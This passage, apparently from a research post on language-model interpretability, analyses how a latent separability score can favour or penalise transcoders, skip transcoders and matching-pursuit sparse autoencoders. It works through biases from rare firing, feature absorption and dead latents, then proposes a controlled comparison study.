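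MP-SAEs won't necessarily have low separability on language models, because probing uses the best latent for each concept, while the separability score averages over all latents. Choi and colleagues found many duplicate atoms in MP-SAEs and ReLU SAEs, and duplicates affect the two measures differently. Suppose two nearly identical atoms share the concept "French", and each fires on half of the French texts and on nothing else. Each has an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 1 but a separability score of 1, because a special rule sets the score to 1 for any latent that fires for only one concept.

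*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* is the closest test for transcoders, though it compares them with neurons. It used the same kind of probing tasks on eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The MLP's own neurons, with only the most active kept for each token, matched or beat the transcoder on every model. In the published separability scores, by contrast, SAEs easily beat neurons, but those neurons were active on every input. Keeping only the most active would make them fire rarely, which by itself tends to raise the score.

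### Predicting an output instead of rebuilding it

In the French and chess example, the MLP writes the same direction at the same strength for two unrelated concepts. An SAE on the MLP's output has one latent, which takes the value 2 for both. Its distributions for French and chess are therefore identical, and it scores 0. The transcoder's French latent takes the value 2 on French text and never fires on chess, and its chess latent does the reverse, so both score 1.

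This gap is the largest possible, and it requires the two concepts to drive the MLP equally hard. Suppose instead that French has a strength of 2 or 3, equally often, and chess has a strength of 3 or 4. The output SAE's latent now takes the value 1 or 2 on French text and 2 or 3 on chess. The mixture of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, so

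$$D = \sqrt{1.5 - 1} \approx 0.71 .$$

The latent is as polysemantic as before, but its score has risen from 0 to 0.71. Real concepts rarely have exactly the same range of strengths, so the score probably understates how much a transcoder gains by separating them.

If French and chess never occur together in training, the transcoder may merge them into a single latent, which would also score 0 in the original example.

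The choice of labels can also reverse the result. In the agreement example, the output SAE needs one latent, for any agreement error. The plain transcoder has one latent for each of the two kinds of error, and the skip transcoder has a single latent, for a plural subject with a plural verb. If the four combinations are equally common, these are the scores with zeros counted and without the special rule:

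| | Labels: error or correct | Labels: plural or singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the output | 1 | 0 |
| Transcoder, each latent | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Skip transcoder | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The special rule raises every 0.56 to 1 because each latent with that score fires under only one label. The SAE then ties with the transcoders on the first set of labels and loses completely to them on the second.

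Transcoders have an advantage when the labels describe the input text, while SAEs trained on the MLP's output have an advantage when the labels describe the MLP's response. The datasets behind the published scores label properties of the text, such as its topic. Transcoders should therefore score higher on datasets like these than SAEs trained on MLP outputs, though an SAE trained on the MLP's input might do as well as a transcoder.

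### Concepts that bypass the latents

The separability score covers only latents, so it leaves out a skip transcoder's linear path. If the MLP passes on a text's topic linearly, the skip transcoder may have no latent for topic, while a plain transcoder needs latents to represent it.

The rank-30 linear map from the earlier example takes up 60 of a plain transcoder's latents, which has little direct effect on the average. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, removing those 60 from the average can change it by at most about 0.004. Removing them could raise or lower the average, because latents that carry topic would score high, while latents that carry something unrelated to the labels, such as sentence length, would score close to 0.

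The indirect effect could be much larger. Suppose both transcoders have 32 active latents per token, and the plain one uses 30 of them for the linear map. Its other 15,940 latents share the remaining two slots, so over 120,000 tokens each fires about 15 times on average. In the skip transcoder, where all 32 slots are free, the average is 240. With four concepts and ten bins, a latent whose activations are unrelated to the concept would score about 0.20 from sampling noise alone if it fired 240 times, and far higher if it fired 15 times. The plain transcoder could therefore have the higher separability score just because most of its latents fire rarely.

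Real transcoders are unlikely to use nearly all their active latents for a linear map. But the example still gives a reason to expect the skip version to score slightly lower before any correction for rare firing, even if its latents are equally clean. The two versions had almost the same automated interpretability scores on Pythia-160M.

Information that takes the linear path may also matter little to the model's behaviour. In an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* replaced the MLP with its most active neurons and a trained linear correction. Adding a path from the input reduced the reconstruction error but did not bring the model's predictions closer to the original's. But Paulo and colleagues found that adding a skip path to a transcoder improved the model's predictions. Researchers could test whether the path carries labelled concepts by scoring its strongest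 directions as if they were latents.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit can raise or lower the separability score, depending on which concepts overlap. The earlier worked examples show both effects if each is extended to a pair of inputs that differ in one concept.

For the first pair, a dog gives the activation $2p_1 + 0.5c$ and another mammal gives $2p_1$, where $p_1$ is "mammal" and $c$ is "dog". A TopK encoder that keeps two latents selects "mammal" and "bird" ($p_2$) for both animals, with the same values, so their codes are identical. Under matching pursuit, "dog" fires only for the dog.

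The second pair uses the atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$. One concept gives the activation $2d_1 + d_2 = (2.8, 0.6)$, and the other gives $2d_1 + 0.6d_3 = (2, 0.6)$. Matching pursuit chooses $d_1$ and then $d_3$ for both, and $d_3$ has the value 0.6 each time. TopK chooses $d_1$ and $d_2$ for both, but $d_2$ has the value 2.60 for the first concept and 1.96 for the second.

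This table gives each latent's separability score and the average over the latents that fire at all. The true code is the one used to construct the activations.

| Inputs | Code | Scores of the latents that fire | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or other mammal | TopK | $p_1$: 0, $p_2$: 0 | 0 |
| Dog or other mammal | Matching pursuit | $p_1$: 0, $c$: 1 | 0.50 |
| Dog or other mammal | True code | $p_1$: 0, $c$: 1 | 0.50 |
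| $(2.8, 0.6)$ or $(2, 0.6)$ | TopK | $d_1$: 1, $d_2$: 1 | 1 |
| $(2.8, 0.6)$ or $(2, 0.6)$ | Matching pursuit | $d_1$: 1, $d_3$: 0 | 0.50 |
| $(2.8, 0.6)$ or $(2, 0.6)$ | True code | $d_1$: 0, $d_2$: 1, $d_3$: 1 | 0.67 |

On the second pair, TopK scores higher than the true code. Its $d_2$ latent fires on both concepts, although only one contains $d_2$, and scores 1 because it fires at different strengths. Its $d_1$ latent also scores 1, although $d_1$ is equally strong in both concepts, because interference from $d_2$ changes the latent's value. Interference, which matching pursuit is supposed to remove, can therefore raise the separability score.

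TopK's lead on the second pair is also fragile, because it depends on differences in activation strength. Suppose the strength of each activation varies by up to 30 percent in either direction, with every value equally likely. Then the ranges of TopK's $d_1$ and $d_2$ latents overlap between the two concepts, and their average score falls from 1 to 0.71. Matching pursuit's average also falls, from 0.50 to 0.37. The scores on the first pair don't change, because "dog" is still either on or off.

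Which pair is more typical depends on the data. Matching pursuit should do better when similar concepts exclude one another, as dog breeds do in a photo of one dog, and worse when they occur together, as they often do in text. This would fit the probing results of Choi and colleagues, where MP-SAEs did well on images and badly on language. This explanation is only a guess, since the image and language tests also differ in their tasks and measures.

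ConSDL's results suggest that iteration alone doesn't explain the MP-SAE's low scores, which more likely come from its greedy choices or its duplicate atoms. ConSDL also takes many steps to encode each activation, but it adjusts all the coefficients together instead of fixing one at a time, and it penalises similar atoms that fire together. On language models, its features did about as well in probing as those of the one-step SAEs.

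Greedy choices may also make the score vary between training runs. Choi and colleagues matched atoms across runs that differed only in random seed, then compared the matched atoms' directions and their latents' activations. The MP-SAE's directions agreed nearly as well as ConSDL's, but its activations agreed much less. Two runs can therefore learn similar atoms that fire on different inputs, which can change the score because separability depends on when a latent fires.

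*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes the region where a latent fires as a cone under both TopK and matching pursuit, but says the cone's shape and activation pattern are much more flexible under matching pursuit. Its matching pursuit encoder chooses the atom with the largest absolute score, so a latent can take negative values, which can itself affect separability. For example, a latent with the value 1 on sports and −1 on business would get a separability score of 1, although it responds to both topics. The encoder that Costa and colleagues used almost never gives negative values, so the two versions could get different separability scores even with the same dictionary.

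### When a worse detector scores higher

Feature absorption can raise a latent's separability score by making it miss part of its concept. For example, a latent for words that start with S should score 0 when the labels are "noun" and "adjective", because first letters have nothing to do with parts of speech. It does score 0 if it fires at the same strength on every S-word and S-words are equally common among nouns and adjectives.

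Now suppose that latents for particular adjectives, such as "short" and "small", take over the S direction. The general latent then fires only on S-nouns, so the special rule raises its score from 0 to 1. But it has become a worse detector of S-words. If half of the S-words are adjectives, its recall falls from 1 to 0.5 and its F1 score from 1 to 0.67. The latents for single adjectives also score 1, so the whole group looks perfectly monosemantic.

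Partial absorption can have the same effect. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a measure of partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires, but more weakly, when a specific latent is active. If the S latent has the value 1 on nouns and 0.4 on adjectives, its two distributions don't overlap, so it again scores 1.

When the labels match the concept, absorption can lower a latent's score but not raise it. If the labels are "starts with S" and "starts with another letter", a latent that fires on every S-word scores 1. If it misses a fifth of them, its score falls to 0.78 when zeros are counted and the special rule isn't used. With the special rule, the score stays at 1 despite the missed words.

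Absorption may have influenced the published scores. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured how often it occurs in SAEs of several widths. Absorption affected 22 to 32 percent of words in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. It affected at most 2.4 percent in every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, which also tended to have higher separability scores in the work of Fereidouni and colleagues. But their SAEs had L0 values between 93 and 285, where absorption may have been too rare to explain much of the increase in scores.

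The effect could be larger for MP-SAEs, because they showed much more absorption than standard SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They could therefore score higher than standard SAEs on separability while detecting concepts less reliably.

### Sparsity, width and site

Two methods with equally clean latents could still score differently if their latents fire at different rates. A latent's score is biased upwards when it fires rarely, so a method with a lower L0 or a wider dictionary has an advantage. Setting the same number of active latents in advance doesn't guarantee the same L0, because an MP-SAE can select an atom twice. Researchers should measure L0 after training and adjust the MP-SAE's number of steps until the methods' L0 values match.

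Latents that never fire, called dead latents, create a different problem because the definition doesn't specify how to count them. Choi and colleagues found many dead latents in TopK-based SAEs in some settings. Suppose a fifth of an SAE's latents are dead and the rest average 0.70. The SAE scores 0.70 if you leave the dead latents out and 0.56 if you count them as zeros. An MP-SAE with no dead latents and an average of 0.65 would score lower than the SAE under the first convention and higher under the second.

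Width also affects measures that use labels, and a wider dictionary doesn't always score better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to human labels and uses an adjusted score to compare dictionaries of different sizes fairly. For SAEs on the vision model CLIP, the match was best at 512 latents with BatchTopK and at 256 with Matryoshka, and declined at larger widths. This is a reason to compare dictionaries of exactly the same width.

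The published scores can't fully separate the effect of width from that of L0, but separating them may not require training new models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which looks for hidden polysemanticity, uses 252 public SAEs from SAEBench. They cover seven SAE designs, three widths from 4,096 to 65,536 latents, two language models and six levels of sparsity. None is a transcoder or an MP-SAE, but computing the separability score for all of them would show how much the score depends on width and sparsity alone.

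Differences in where the methods are applied in the model are the hardest to correct for afterwards. The published scores come from the end of the residual stream, whereas a transcoder describes one MLP. If that MLP processes punctuation, its latents will score low on news topics even if they are monosemantic. Comparing a transcoder's score for a middle layer with the published 0.709 for an SAE on AG News would therefore reveal little about the methods themselves.

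### A fair test

A fair comparison would start with a single MLP in a middle layer and train several networks on the same text, all with the same width and measured L0. The matched comparison in *DifFRACT* is a useful model for this. The networks would include:

- a TopK SAE on the MLP's output and another on its input
- a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder, both with TopK
- an MP-SAE on the output and another on the input
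- TopK SAEs with tied weights at both sites

The SAE on the MLP's input is needed because without it, a transcoder's lead could come from either its encoder's input or its training target. An MP-SAE differs from a standard SAE both in how it selects latents and in having tied weights, so comparing it with a tied TopK SAE isolates the effect of the selection rule.

To keep rare firing from determining the result, the researchers could drop every latent with fewer than 1,000 firings and sample exactly 1,000 from each of the rest, with at most one per text. With four concepts and ten bins, a latent with no preference would then score about 0.10 in every method. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, a latent fires on one token in 256 on average, so collecting 1,000 firings takes about 256,000 tokens for a typical latent and more for one that fires less often. The study should also report how many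 latents each method loses at this step, because dropping most of a dictionary could hide its faults. It should report scores both with and without zeros counted.

Shuffling the labels would measure the bias that remains. A second baseline, dictionaries with random atoms and the same L0, would measure how much of the score comes from sparsity. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that this share could be large. It applies the MonoSemanticity Score to SAEs trained on vectors that represent places on Earth. The vectors' raw dimensions scored no better than a feature that fires equally everywhere. SAEs whose decoders stayed frozen throughout training achieved 83 to 87 percent of the trained SAEs' gain over that level, and 69 to 81 percent on a geographic version of the score. Comparing the trained SAEs only with raw dimensions would have made the whole gain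 look like the result of learning good directions. The MLP's neurons, with only the most active kept, would be another useful baseline because they are sparse but involve no new training.

Each network needs several training runs. Chanin calculates how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$, estimated from five runs, two single scores must differ by about $3.9s$ to be reliably different at the 95 percent level. If the study instead compares averages over five runs of each method, a standard t-test requires a difference of only about $1.5s$.

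The score also needs testing, because Chanin found two established metrics in SAEBench that got worse as SAEs trained. He checked metrics against artificial data with known features. For separability, the labels could be groups of four sibling features that never fire together. If the score worked as intended, a dictionary that matched the true features would average close to 0 on these labels, since most of its features have little to do with any one group of siblings. A method could therefore raise its average just by making unrelated latents fire rarely or unevenly, so the study should also report the best latent's F1 score for each concept. A language model with known neurons, such as the one in *Sparse Transformer*, could provide the same check on real text. The best method would be the one whose separability score is closest to that of the true neurons, even if another method scores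 higher.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reading the MLP's input keeps concepts separate | The transcoder and the SAE on the input both beat the SAE on the output |
| Predicting the MLP's output gives cleaner latents | The transcoder also beats the SAE on the input |
| The skip path carries labelled concepts | The skip transcoder trails the plain one at equal firing counts, and the path's strongest directions score well above random ones |
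| Matching pursuit separates similar concepts | The MP-SAE beats the tied TopK SAE when the labelled concepts are similar but exclude one another |
| Matching pursuit confuses concepts that occur together | The MP-SAE trails the tied TopK SAE on texts that mix similar concepts |
| Absorption raises the score | Separability is higher, but the best latent's F1 score for each concept is lower |
| Rare firing raises the score | The lead disappears at equal firing counts, and shuffled labels give a similar lead without that correction |
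| Sparsity matters more than learned directions | Random dictionaries score nearly as high as trained ones |
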